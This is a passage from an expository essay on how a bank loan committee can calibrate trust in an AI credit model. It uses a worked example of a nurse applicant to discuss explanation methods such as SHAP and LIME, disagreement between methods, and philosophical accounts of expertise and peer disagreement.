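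The advisers' agreement was also weaker evidence than it appeared. Three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, would be unanimous on 37% of cases. These three appear to have been unanimous on between half and two thirds of cases, judging by how the participants' overall rates of agreement with the panel compare with their rates for unanimous and split panels. This is unsurprising, because all the trees were trained on the same 500 examples. A bank that bought three loan models trained on the same credit records should expect the same problem.

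### Whether members should trust the system equally

Some researchers hold that everyone in a team should trust an AI system to the same degree, because uncooperative members could undermine the rest. Cui and Yasseri (2024) repeat this claim in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*. A loan committee, for example, has practical reasons to agree on how much to trust its model. If the analyst redoes every file that the model has already assessed while the data scientist accepts the model's results unchecked, they will duplicate some work and leave other work undone. Applicants may also get different answers depending on who is at the meeting.

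The evidence for this claim is thin. Cui and Yasseri give it one sentence, and the study they cite, *Trust consensus within culturally diverse teams*, is not about AI. Agreement also doesn't help if members agree on the wrong level of trust. If the model is unreliable on self-employed applicants, three members who all trust it at 0.9 on those applicants will coordinate smoothly and approve bad loans.

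A better argument for uniformity is that members with the same evidence about the same kind of case should reach the same level of trust. If members' trust differs, either some have seen things that others haven't, or at least one is badly calibrated. Sharing what they have seen would tend to bring their levels of trust closer together, and any remaining difference would be a reason to look for a mistake.

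The case for variety is that a committee needs a member who always reads the file before adopting the model's output, because that member can catch an error that the others would have copied. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, in the Computational Model Library, offers some support. It describes a simulation in which a diverse jury can spend less of its attention on redundant information.

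The copying example shows how large the benefit might be. Suppose that an average of one of the three members copies the system on each file. Each member could copy a third of the time, or one member could always copy while the other two never do.

| System's accuracy | Majority right if each copies a third of the time | Majority right if one always copies and two never do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.2% | 78.4% |
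| 90% | 85.1% | 86.8% |

Unequal copying is better in both rows because two members never copy the same error. Unequal copying also cuts unanimous errors from 5.1% to 2.7% with the 70% accurate system. But with the 90% accurate system, three members who copied every output would be even more accurate, at 90%.

The main objection is that variety may lower reliance without raising accuracy. Suppose a sceptic who is right 70% of the time judges files independently of a system that is right 90% of the time. They will disagree on 34% of files, and the system will be right on 79% of those. If she persuaded the committee every time, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%. When there are only two possible answers, overruling the system raises accuracy only if the system is wrong on more than half of the overruled files.

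The experiments partly support this objection. In the COMPAS experiment, highly diverse groups followed COMPAS's output less often but were not significantly more accurate, although their members differed in their views of defendants and not necessarily in their trust in COMPAS. Cui and Yasseri report a similar limit for differences in thinking style, which help a team until the added difficulty of coordination outweighs the benefit.

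Distinguishing trust from checking resolves much of the disagreement. An analyst can believe that the model is right on nine salaried applicants in ten and still read each file before she sees the model's output. Her vote is then independent evidence, even if she trusts the model as much as her colleagues do. A sceptic who looks at the output first and objects out of general suspicion makes the group's trust more varied but adds hardly any evidence. The argument for varied trust is therefore mainly an argument for independent judgment, and it gives a committee little reason to want a member who trusts the model too much or too little.

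## Why members read the same explanation differently

Members who agree with an output may still disagree about the reasons for it. An explanation is whatever the system shows as grounds for its output, and a member's reading of it is what they think it shows and what action they think it justifies. A loan committee is likely to see a list of weighted factors or a short written rationale, and members can easily read too much into either.

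### Weighted factors

Suppose the next applicant is a nurse who is six months into his first hospital job and has little debt. The loan model puts his chance of default at 56%, so it predicts that he will default. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the model uses only two facts about him. The table gives the chance of default it would assign to each combination.

| Employment history | Average debt | Low debt |
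|---|---|---|
| Long | 20% | 10% |
| Short | 70% | 56% |

A popular method called SHAP explains a prediction by comparing the applicant with a baseline, here a typical applicant with a long employment history, average debt and a 20% chance of default. The nurse's chance of default is 36 points higher, and SHAP divides those points between the two factors. It replaces the typical applicant's facts with the nurse's one at a time, in every order, and averages the effect of each. A short employment history adds 50 points if it goes in first and 46 if it goes in second, so its weight is 48. Low debt removes 10 points if it goes in first and 14 if it goes in second, so its weight is −12. The weights add up to 36, and "short employment history" is the top factor.

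LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the nurse's file, runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. LIME then gives the weights as the explanation.

Both methods describe how the model behaves, but neither shows that a short employment history causes default. New hires in the bank's records may have defaulted more often because they had few savings. If the model has no data on savings, it may have learnt to use employment history as a substitute. The weights also don't show whether the prediction is right, because SHAP divides a wrong prediction into factors in the same way as a right one.

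The weights also depend on the choice of baseline. If SHAP compares the nurse with a typical new hire, whose chance of default is 70%, his employment history gets a weight of zero because it is the same as the baseline's. The nurse and the model have not changed, but the weights now explain why he looks safer than other new hires instead of why he looks riskier than most applicants. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise warns that a factor can matter under one baseline and not under another.

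### Written rationales

A written rationale for the same prediction might be "The applicant's short time in work suggests an unstable income." This is easier to follow than a weight of 48, but it may not describe how the model made the prediction. The loan model has no data on income stability. A language model asked to explain the prediction could have added that reason because people often give reasons like it.

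*Rationalization* (2017) used machine translation techniques to generate rationales for an AI agent's behaviour, and people found them more satisfying than other kinds of explanation. The paper left open how inaccurate a rationale could become before people lost confidence in the agent.

Current language models can argue for opposite decisions. For an experiment on AI advice, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write four replies to each of several everyday dilemmas (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026). The replies argued for each of the two possible decisions twice, once from each of two opposing values. A well-written rationale is therefore weak evidence of how a system reached its output.

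### Three questions about one factor

The committee sees "short employment history" at the top of the nurse's list and discusses whether the explanation is right.

Suppose an AI system predicts that a loan applicant has a 56% chance of default and gives a short employment history as the reason. The data scientist says this explanation is correct, because the predicted chance fell to 10% when she changed the history in the file from short to long. The analyst says it is wrong, because a short history is a warning sign in someone who keeps losing jobs, but this applicant has only just qualified for a secure profession. The chair says it isn't good enough, because the bank would have to defend refusing a nurse whose only fault is being new to work.

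They think they disagree about one thing, but each is answering a different question, and all three could be correct.

| Member | Question | Answer | What would count against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | What does the explanation show about the model? | The model relied mainly on employment history | The prediction hardly changes when someone alters the history |
| Analyst | Is the factor a good reason in this case? | No, newly qualified nurses are safe borrowers | Newly qualified nurses default as often as other new hires |
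| Chair | Does it justify refusing the loan? | No, the bank could not defend the refusal | The likely loss is too large, or the bank's rules require a refusal |

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the data scientist and the chair accept the analyst's point and treat the nurse as if he had a long employment history, which puts his chance of default at 10%. If the loan would earn the bank $4,000 when repaid and lose it $20,000 in a default, it is worth making at any chance of default below

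4,000 / (4,000 + 20,000) ≈ 17%

so the bank should lend. If the loan would earn only $2,000, the limit falls to about 9%, and the bank should refuse him even though the analyst is right about the factor. A factor can also predict default well and still be one that the bank has decided not to use, such as an applicant's age.

Confusing the questions can also distort members' trust in the model. The chair may conclude that the model failed when the analyst says the explanation is wrong, or that the prediction is sound when the data scientist says the explanation is right. Either remark could change the chair's trust, although neither is about how often the model is right.

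More discussion won't necessarily resolve members' different readings of an explanation. In the COMPAS experiment, discussion did not significantly improve people's understanding of the program. The committee would first have to notice that it is discussing three separate questions.

### Readers with different backgrounds

People's training affects which question they ask. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier ethnographic study in which business analysts and data scientists interpreted the same accuracy score differently. The business analysts used it to judge the system's overall performance, while the data scientists wanted to know what kinds of error the system made. For the ten loan files, a business analyst might ask whether a score of 70% is good enough. A data scientist might see that the three errors were one good applicant whom the model predicted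 would default and two bad loans that it predicted would be repaid.

Ehsan and colleagues compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived three robots. Participants watched the robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. All three robots took the same steps, because the researchers used one recording of a trained agent that always chose the action with the highest learned score. One robot gave reasons for its actions in plain language, one only stated what it was doing, and one displayed the scores. Since the agent had chosen every action by its score, the plain-language reasons could not have described how it chose them.

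People with and without an AI background both had unwarranted faith in the numerical scores, and those with an AI background were more prone to it. The scores showed which action ranked highest, but not why. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, reports that people without an AI background took the scores as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

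A loan committee therefore shouldn't assume that technical training protects a member from reading too much into an explanation. The chair may find a weight of 48 impressive because it is obscure, while the data scientist may treat it as more informative than it is. But participants in the experiment only watched the robots and rated them on qualities such as intelligence and how much confidence they inspired. They made no decisions, so the experiment does not show whether the numbers would have made them follow a wrong output.

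Broader differences between readers may matter too. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier findings that gender and educational background affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust the system, but cautions that this link is not well understood. In *Better Together?* (2024), people new to AI used explanations to judge AI systems, either alone or in groups. One participant said background information can lead to a completely different opinion. Another asked for more explanations than almost anyone else and became less confident because so much information was still missing. Someone who expects an explanation to settle the matter may lose confidence when they see how much it leaves out.

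### When explanation methods contradict each other

Sometimes members disagree because they are not looking at the same explanation. If the data scientist uses SHAP and the analyst uses LIME, their lists of factors may differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered such conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

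All but one of the data scientists thought the sizes of the weights could not be compared across methods. They looked instead at which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures. Suppose the bank's full model uses many facts about the nurse, and two methods list these top four factors.

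| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short employment history (towards default) | Short employment history (towards default) |
| 2 | Low debt (towards repayment) | Low debt (towards default) |
| 3 | Age (towards default) | Loan size (towards default) |
| 4 | Rented home (towards default) | Age (towards default) |

The measures give different results for the same two lists.

- Feature agreement, the share of factors on both lists: 3/4 (employment history, debt and age).
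- Rank agreement, the share that also have the same rank: 2/4 (employment history and debt).
- Sign agreement, the share on both lists that point the same way: 2/4 (employment history and age).
- Signed rank agreement, the share that match in rank and direction: 1/4 (employment history).

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 facts each, than on data about criminal defendants, with seven facts each, perhaps because more facts can be ordered in more ways. They also disagreed at least as much about a neural network, a complex type of model, as about a simple statistical model.

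Two methods can contradict each other and both be right about the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods share settings such as the baseline. Suppose each extra month in work would lower the nurse's predicted chance of default by one percentage point. A method that measures the effect of a small increase gives employment history a weight of −1. SHAP, which compares his history with a typical applicant's, gives it +48. Both signs are correct, because more months in work would lower his predicted risk, and having fewer than a typical applicant raises it.

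The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this argument. Two of the methods they compared measure the effect of small changes, and two others also take into account how large each factor is. The methods within each pair agreed strongly with each other, but the two pairs consistently disagreed.

When two methods conflict, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises first checking that they explain the same output in terms of the same factors, use the same baseline, and fill in omitted factors the same way, then checking how precise each method's estimates are. If the conflict remains, the methods really do disagree. The committee can't avoid all such conflicts by finding an ideal method. The paper cites a proof that no method can have every property on a short list of intuitively desirable ones.

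*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This might reduce arguments in a committee, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right if the bank trained its model to produce it.

People often choose the explanation they find most plausible. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In about a third of cases, participants preferred the one that better matched their intuition. About as often, they cited the method's theory or how recently its paper was published. Krishna and colleagues also asked only 14 practitioners how they resolved such conflicts at work, and 12 of them (86%) used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to.

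Choosing between explanations by intuition defeats one of their purposes, which is to let people check whether the model relies on sensible factors. Suppose a bad model relies on irrelevant factors, but each of three explanation methods gives a sensible-looking list of factors half the time. If the methods' results were independent, at least one list would look sensible for 87.5% of predictions. A member who always picked the most plausible list would rarely notice the problem.

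*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) found some evidence that people rely more on a model whose judgments resemble their own, but only when they don't learn the outcomes. Without that feedback, greater resemblance raised the switch fraction by 0.09, which was not quite statistically significant. The loan committee is often in this position, because it may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays.

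### Explanations and other people's views

A member's response to an explanation can also depend on what the other members say and do. Alsobay (2024), in *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, tested this in a preregistered randomised experiment. Participants made a series of decisions with advice from an algorithm. The experiment examined two kinds of social information, direct conversation and summaries of peers' decisions, and how these combined with explanations of the algorithm's individual predictions and with feedback on performance.

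Neither conversation nor summaries changed participants' trust in the algorithm on average, but both changed how much explanations and feedback affected that trust.

| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | Without an explanation | With an explanation | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| After a conversation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Here the conversation leaves the mean at 0.60 but removes the explanation's effect. A conversation that doubled the explanation's effect could also leave the mean unchanged. A bank that tested a new explanation on staff working alone could therefore misjudge how it would affect a committee.

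One possible reason is that colleagues also interpret the explanation when they give their opinions. If the analyst says that a short history means nothing for a newly qualified nurse, the chair may see the top factor as a flaw in the model. Without her remark, the chair might have seen it as a sign of caution in the model.

Social information, in the form of conversation and summaries, had no detectable effect on how well participants used the algorithm's advice. *Toward an Integrative Study of Human-AI Interaction*, a later thesis (Alsobay, 2025), describes what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that social information changed how feedback and explanations affected reliance but did not make predictions more accurate.

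Alsobay found no average effect, whereas groups in the COMPAS experiment followed the output more than individuals did. The COMPAS groups had to agree on one answer, while Alsobay measured how much each individual relied on the algorithm. One possible explanation is that the COMPAS groups relied on the output more because it helped them settle disagreements, but the tasks also differed.

### Accepting the output but rejecting its grounds

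A member can agree with an output and reject the reasons for it. The analyst might agree that the nurse is too risky, but base that view on his doubtful-looking payslip rather than the reasons the system gave. Park and colleagues studied whether people prefer an AI adviser that shares their reasons or one that reaches the same decision. Their 121 participants worked alone and chose between advisers, so the results apply only indirectly to a committee deciding whether to accept an output.

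Participants completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

| Decision the adviser recommended | Values it argued from | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
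| The one the participant's values favoured | The participant's | 31% |
| The one the participant's values favoured | The opposing value | 29% |
| The other one | The participant's | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative to the decision their values favour, provided that it appeals to those values. But two of the three advisers recommended the favoured decision, and together they received 60% of choices. Participants who wanted that decision could split their choices between two advisers, while those who wanted the alternative had only one to choose. Participants also never said what they would do themselves. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so participants may sometimes have preferred the other one.

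Two advisers recommended the decision that participants' values favoured, and participants showed no clear preference for the one that argued from those values. The advisers' shares differed by only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval from −3.7 to 7.2). This comparison is the most relevant to a member who accepts an output but rejects its grounds. Park and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A committee that likes the output may therefore pay little attention to bad grounds.

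Preferences changed when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks without seeing their advice. The adviser that matched both a participant's reasons and decision gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that matched only the reasons, but no adviser had a clear lead. Participants declined to use any adviser in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about letting one draft a message and 38% about letting one act for them. The consulting and acting choices involved the same six tasks, so the tasks don't explain the difference between them. But all the choices were hypothetical, and the switch from reading advice to assigning new tasks changed several things at once.

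Members' reasons for a vote matter more when the committee must decide whether to rely on the model again. Suppose all three members vote to refuse a nurse's loan application. The data scientist accepts the model's reason about employment history, the analyst doubts the payslip, and the chair thinks the loan is too large. Each considers the other two reasons irrelevant, so the vote is unanimous even though two of the three members reject each reason, including the model's.

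The refusal may still be sound, but the vote is no reason to trust the model more on the next newly qualified nurse. If the refusal letter cites the model's top factor, the bank will also be giving a reason that most of the committee doesn't believe. The outcome of a loan could mislead the committee too. If the bank had lent to the nurse and he had defaulted because his payslip was forged, the committee would count the prediction as correct but would have learnt almost nothing about whether a short employment history is a good reason to refuse a nurse.

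## Whose reading of an explanation should count

The members of the loan committee can hold three different readings of one explanation until they have to write to the nurse, when they need one decision and reasons they can defend. The bank's rules can let one member make the final decision, but that member may still be wrong about how the model treats new hires. The committee therefore has to ask both who should decide and whose reading is most likely to be true.

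### Four answers, and the applicant's claim

The analyst can argue that her reading should count because she is the domain expert. The listed factors describe a borrower, and someone who doesn't know borrowers can't tell whether six months in work is a warning sign or normal for a newly qualified nurse.

The data scientist can answer that her colleagues may not know what they are reading. The weight of 48 on the nurse's employment history falls to zero if the baseline is a typical new hire. Members who don't know this could spend an hour arguing about a number that depends on a comparison none of them had in mind. She can say that the technical reading should come first, because any mistake in it will carry over into everything the others conclude.

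A third position is that every member's reading should count equally. Favouring one member is arbitrary if nobody has shown that they read explanations better than the others, and pooling independent readings cancels some of their errors.

The chair's claim rests on accountability, because the chair signs the refusal and answers for it to the bank. Someone who must defend a reason should be able to believe it, and someone who will be blamed for a mistake has a motive to avoid one. But the same motive may lead the chair to choose the reading that is easiest to defend, such as "the model flagged him". Accountability is therefore a strong reason to let the chair decide, but it gives little reason to think that the chair has read the explanation correctly.

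The nurse is not on the committee, but he may know facts that nobody on it does. Suppose he worked as a care assistant at the same hospital for four years before he qualified, and the application form asked only about his present job. "Short employment history" would then be false of him, even if it correctly describes what the model used. With a long history, the model would put his chance of default at 10%. On the larger of the two margins considered earlier, the bank stops lending at 17%, so he would get the loan. He obviously wants the loan, but a letter from the hospital would settle whether he had worked there. He has special knowledge only of his own life, not of the model or of how often nurses default.

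### Testing the case for the domain expert

The argument for following the analyst has three premises: the dispute is about lending, she is more reliable on lending than her colleagues, and the committee can tell that she is.

Sometimes the committee is arguing about what the model did. If the chair thinks it lowered the nurse's score because of his low debt and the data scientist thinks it was because of his employment history, the analyst's ten years of reading loan files won't help her say who is right. But technical questions often depend partly on a question about lending, where her experience does help. For example, whether SHAP should compare the nurse with a typical applicant or with a typical new hire depends on which comparison is useful to a lender, and the software can't determine that. The dispute is therefore about lending more often than it seems, but the committee has to check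 each time.

The analyst's experience may also prove less than she thinks. Suppose she remembers twelve newly qualified nurses with low debt, all of whom repaid. If 56% of such nurses defaulted, all twelve would repay only about once in 19,000 times (0.44 to the twelfth power), so she has good reason to reject the model's figure. But if 17% defaulted, which is the bank's limit, all twelve would still repay about one time in nine, so her memories don't show that the bank should lend. The bank had also chosen to lend to these twelve, who may have been safer than the applicants it refused.

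She can reply that she need not know the exact rate. She only has to judge nurses better than her two colleagues do, and she has met more of them. That is fair, but it doesn't mean that the chair should simply copy her figure. As Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out, an adviser with excellent judgement may lack information that the listener has. The listener should then adopt the probability that the adviser would hold if she had that information too:

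P(H | adviser holds P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim in question, P is the listener's probability, P′ is the adviser's, and X is what only the listener knows. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru. Suppose the analyst puts the nurse's chance of default at 8%, but the chair has just heard that the nurse's hospital will close. The chair should tell the analyst and adopt her revised figure, which might be 30%. Elga adds that complete deference is rarely reasonable, since an opinion can be so odd that it shows something has gone wrong with the adviser.

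### How the committee can tell who knows best

The last premise seems to create a problem, because the chair would hardly need the analyst if the chair knew enough about lending to see that she was right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence.

- Arguments: the chair may notice that the analyst answers every objection while the data scientist leaves some unanswered. This is a weak sign of expertise, because a polished speaker can give the same impression.
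- Agreement: other credit analysts may take the same view.
- Appraisals: people who know the field may vouch for one of the two, directly or through qualifications.
- Interests: one of them may gain if the committee accepts her reading.
- Track record: one of them may have been right more often in the past.

Agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. If a second analyst, having heard the first, agrees 80% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, Goldman shows that her agreement adds nothing, even though she does not follow the first blindly. If she agreed 80% of the time when the first was right and only 40% when the first was wrong, her agreement would double the odds that the first was right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general. It might fail because followers can choose their leaders well. If the second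 analyst has worked with many colleagues and copies only this one, her choice is some evidence that this one is good.

Information about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies. On the loan committee, though, both experts may have something to gain, because one built the model and the other might be replaced by it.

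Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anyone can judge. Only an astronomer can say now whether Santa Fe will see an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Similarly, if the analyst says that a borrower will repay a loan, the whole committee will find out within a few years whether the analyst was right.

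But the committee would need a long record. If the analyst and the data scientist were equally good judges and disagreed about ten loans, the analyst would still be right on seven or more 17% of the time. If they disagreed about 20, she would still be right on 14 or more 6% of the time. And if the bank refuses newly qualified nurses on the data scientist's advice, it will never learn whether the analyst was right about them.

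*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up the search for a solution. That seems too pessimistic for a standing committee. Goldman's example of someone who can't look up a track record is a juror, who hears rival witnesses once and can't investigate them. The chair works with the same two people for years and can ask the bank for their results.

Even when all three premises are true, the committee may do better by voting. The table assumes a yes-or-no question that the three members judge independently.

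| Analyst right | Each colleague right | Committee right if it follows the analyst | Committee right by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 79.2% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 86.8% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 92.8% |

If her colleagues are right 70% of the time, the analyst has to be right about 85% of the time before the committee gains by following her alone. The committee therefore needs to know roughly how much better she is than her colleagues, not just that she is the best judge.

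### When two members judge equally well

Sometimes the committee has no reason to think either of two members is the better judge of a question. Philosophers call such people peers. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. Over years of doing this, they have been right equally often when they disagreed. This time one gets $43 a head and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should regard the two answers as about equally likely to be correct.

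Neither friend can reasonably argue, "It's $43, so you must have slipped", because that argument relies on the calculation in dispute. A reason to favour one's own answer has to be independent of that calculation, such as knowing that the other person has had more wine.

Elga defends the same conclusion by asking what would happen if people favoured their own readings. Suppose the analyst starts with no reason to think she reads explanations better than the data scientist, but is 70% confident in her own reading whenever they differ. After 100 disagreements, she would believe she had been right about 70 times and was clearly the better reader, even though nobody had checked any of the cases.

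You can treat someone as a peer and still dismiss some of their answers. If the friend had said $450 a head, more than the whole bill, Christensen would let the other friend ignore it, because checking a share against the total is much more dependable than mental arithmetic. A loan committee has similar checks. If the analyst says that the model marked the nurse down for having no savings, the data scientist doesn't have to compromise. She can show the analyst the list of inputs, which has no entry for savings.

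Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. To adapt one of his examples to the committee, suppose the bank's records, properly read, make it 30% likely that newly qualified nurses are risky borrowers. The analyst misreads them and says 70%, and the chair misreads them more badly and says 90%. Splitting the difference gives 80%, which is further from what the records support than the analyst's original 70%. It is hard to believe that sharing their opinions made 80% the reasonable figure.

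Kelly thinks the records and the opinions both count. If one peer has read the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, both should revise their views, but the one who misread it should revise more. In *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) had argued that a peer's disagreement is not in itself a reason to change a view reached by thorough scrutiny. In the later paper, he holds that it usually is. Even a mathematician with a valid proof should lose some confidence if one colleague after another checks it independently and calls it invalid.

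Kelly is probably right that averaging a misreading with a worse one does not make it reasonable. But his view is hard to apply, because the analyst and the chair each believe they have read the records correctly, so each could claim the right to adjust their view less. Elga's and Christensen's approach needs only information that both sides can accept, such as their past results. A committee could sensibly start by rereading the records together. If the two still disagree and neither has better past results, the other members should treat the two readings as equally likely.

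They might prefer to agree to disagree. Christensen argues against this with a medical example. Two doctors study the same patient, and each is 65% confident in a different diagnosis. If the first doctor is right, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for that doctor to order the treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion just as well. The chair is in a similar position when refusing the nurse after granting that the analyst's reading is as well supported as the data scientist's. The chair would need a further reason to refuse, such as the size of the possible loss.

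That further reason can be decisive. Suppose the analyst puts the nurse's chance of default at 10%, the data scientist accepts the model's 56%, and the committee considers the two figures equally likely to be correct. His chance of default is then 33%, and the bank refuses him. It would lend only if the committee thought the analyst's figure was at least about 85% likely to be correct. Giving both readings equal weight therefore leads to the same decision here as siding with the data scientist.

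These arguments apply only to people who are equally reliable on the question at hand, so they don't support giving every member equal weight on every question. Elga notes that someone may be a peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia. The data scientist and the analyst might be equally good at reading a table of past defaults but far from equal in understanding what a SHAP baseline means.

### Members and applicants who get too little credit

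Members may discount a colleague's reading for good or bad reasons. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes the wrong done when a hearer, out of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, for example, an all-white jury disbelieves a truthful black defendant.

Suppose the analyst is right about nurses 90% of the time, but the chair rates her at 70% because of her accent. The chair would then see no reason to follow her instead of taking a vote. If her colleagues are each right 70% of the time, the vote slightly lowers the accuracy of the bank's committee, from 90% to 86.8%. The chair has also wronged the analyst, even on the files where the vote comes out right.

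A listener can discount what someone says without doing them an injustice in Fricker's sense. The chair who gave little weight to the analyst's praise of the model because the analyst rarely sees self-employed applicants was responding to evidence about her experience. A chair who has honestly misremembered the analyst's record is mistaken but not prejudiced. It helps to ask whether the chair would have given the same remark the same weight if it had come from someone else with the same experience.

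The nurse is in a weaker position than the analyst because he is not in the room, has no track record with the committee, and wants the money. These are ordinary reasons for caution, so a prejudiced member can easily doubt him without anyone, including that member, noticing the prejudice. The committee can reduce this risk by asking which document would confirm his account before considering whether he seems believable.

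Rank can distort a discussion in a similar way, even if nobody is prejudiced. Members may accept the chair's reading because the chair writes their appraisals. To find out whether this happens in a real team, a researcher would need each member's reading from before the meeting, the reading the team adopted, and a later check on which was right. If the team adopted the senior member's reading as often when it was wrong as when it was right, rank would be a more likely explanation than expertise. The researcher would also have to separate rank from profession, since the senior member is often the most experienced practitioner.

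### Dividing the dispute by question

The committee could have different members judge different questions. The data scientist would settle what the explanation shows about the model, the analyst whether the factor is a good reason in the nurse's case, and the chair whether it justifies refusing him. This division draws on Elga's point that a person's reliability varies by issue.

A calculation shows what the committee might gain. Suppose that each member is right 90% of the time on their own question and 70% of the time on the other two, that all errors are independent, and that the chair's question has a right answer.

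| Who settles the three questions | All three answers right |
|---|---|
| One member settles them all | 44% |
| A majority settles each one | 65% |
| Each goes to the member competent on it | 73% |

How much a group gains by dividing the dispute depends on how much more accurate the specialists are. If they were right only 80% of the time on their own questions, the group would get all three answers right 51% of the time by dividing the dispute and 56% of the time by majority vote.

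The main objection is that the committee can't always separate the questions. In one of Elga's examples, two friends can judge each other's arithmetic without first agreeing on the answer to a multiplication problem. But in another, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, also disagree about whether humans have souls and what rights people have. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related matters, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion either.

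In a loan committee, for example, whether the evidence about nurses is good enough depends partly on how bad it would be to refuse a safe applicant, which is a question for the chair. If the analyst thinks the chair is too lenient with young borrowers, she may also distrust the chair's judgement of the evidence. The chair may think the analyst's caution affects how she reads the same records.

Elga argues that people need not abandon every controversial opinion that a clever friend rejects, because they may also disagree with the friend on related matters and so have reason to trust the friend's judgment less. In a committee, the same reasoning could do harm, because members could dismiss one another over several related disagreements that nobody had checked. Christensen's demand for independent reasons suggests that members should set aside the related disputes as well as the original one,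 and judge one another by results that both sides accept.

The committee can easily divide questions that form a sequence rather than a tangle, as long as it answers them in order. For example, the chair needs the analyst's estimate of the risk before deciding whether to refuse, but can take that estimate as given.

### Disputes that a changed input can settle

When two readings of the model predict different outputs for a slightly altered file, the committee can test them by altering the file and running the model on it. Suppose the bank's full model also takes account of occupation. The analyst thinks the model penalises the nurse as much as any other new hire. The data scientist thinks its estimate already reflects the lower risk of lending to nurses. If the data scientist is right, lowering the 56% because he is a nurse would count the same fact twice.

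To find out which reading is right, the data scientist can change the man's occupation in the input from nurse to shop assistant and leave everything else the same. The output should stay at 56% if the analyst is right and rise if the data scientist is. If it rises to 75%, the model's output was already lower because he is a nurse, and the analyst needs some other reason to think 56% is too high.

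The chair can follow this test without knowing how the model works. Goldman points out that people who can't repair an air-conditioning system can still see whether it runs after the repair. If members write down their predictions before each test, the group can also build a record of who reads the model well in minutes instead of years. A good record would be a reason to trust a member's account of the model, but not their opinion of nurses.

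The committee has to choose the changes carefully. Altering one file shows how the model treats one applicant, and the same change can affect another applicant differently. Low debt, for example, has a different effect for new hires than for people with a long employment history. An altered file may also describe an impossible person, such as a 23-year-old with 20 years in work. The model was not trained on anyone like that, so its output may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. Some readings can't be tested directly because they don't match any input. If a written rationale mentions "unstable income" and the model has no such input, the committee can only change the closest one, perhaps employment history, and may be testing a different reading.

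A changed input also cannot show whether newly qualified nurses really default more often. That is a question for the bank's repayment records.

Such a test also can't settle whether a factor is fair or lawful. Suppose the data scientist changes the nurse's age from 23 to 43 and the estimated risk falls by ten points. Everyone can now agree that the model uses age, but they may still disagree about whether a bank should. Even if the estimate had not changed, the model might still disadvantage young people through employment history, since hardly anyone aged 23 has a long one. To decide whether the factor is acceptable, the committee needs the law, the bank's policy and a view of what it owes applicants. The analyst's experience and the data scientist's skill can inform that view, but they don't entitle either person to impose one. The chair has the better claim to decide, because the bank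 needs someone to answer for the choice. The nurse should be heard first, because he will have to live with the consequences.

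## Ways to keep a group's trust in line with the system's reliability

Even after a loan committee decides who has the final say on an explanation, it can trust its model far too much or too little. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) lists confidence scores, explanations and warning cues among the usual remedies. These all change what the system shows its user. A group can also change how its members judge, talk and vote, which needs little new software but takes more of their time.

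There is little direct evidence from groups. The option with the most relevant test is an artificial devil's advocate, but only one experiment supports it, and the result was barely significant.

### Private judgements before the output

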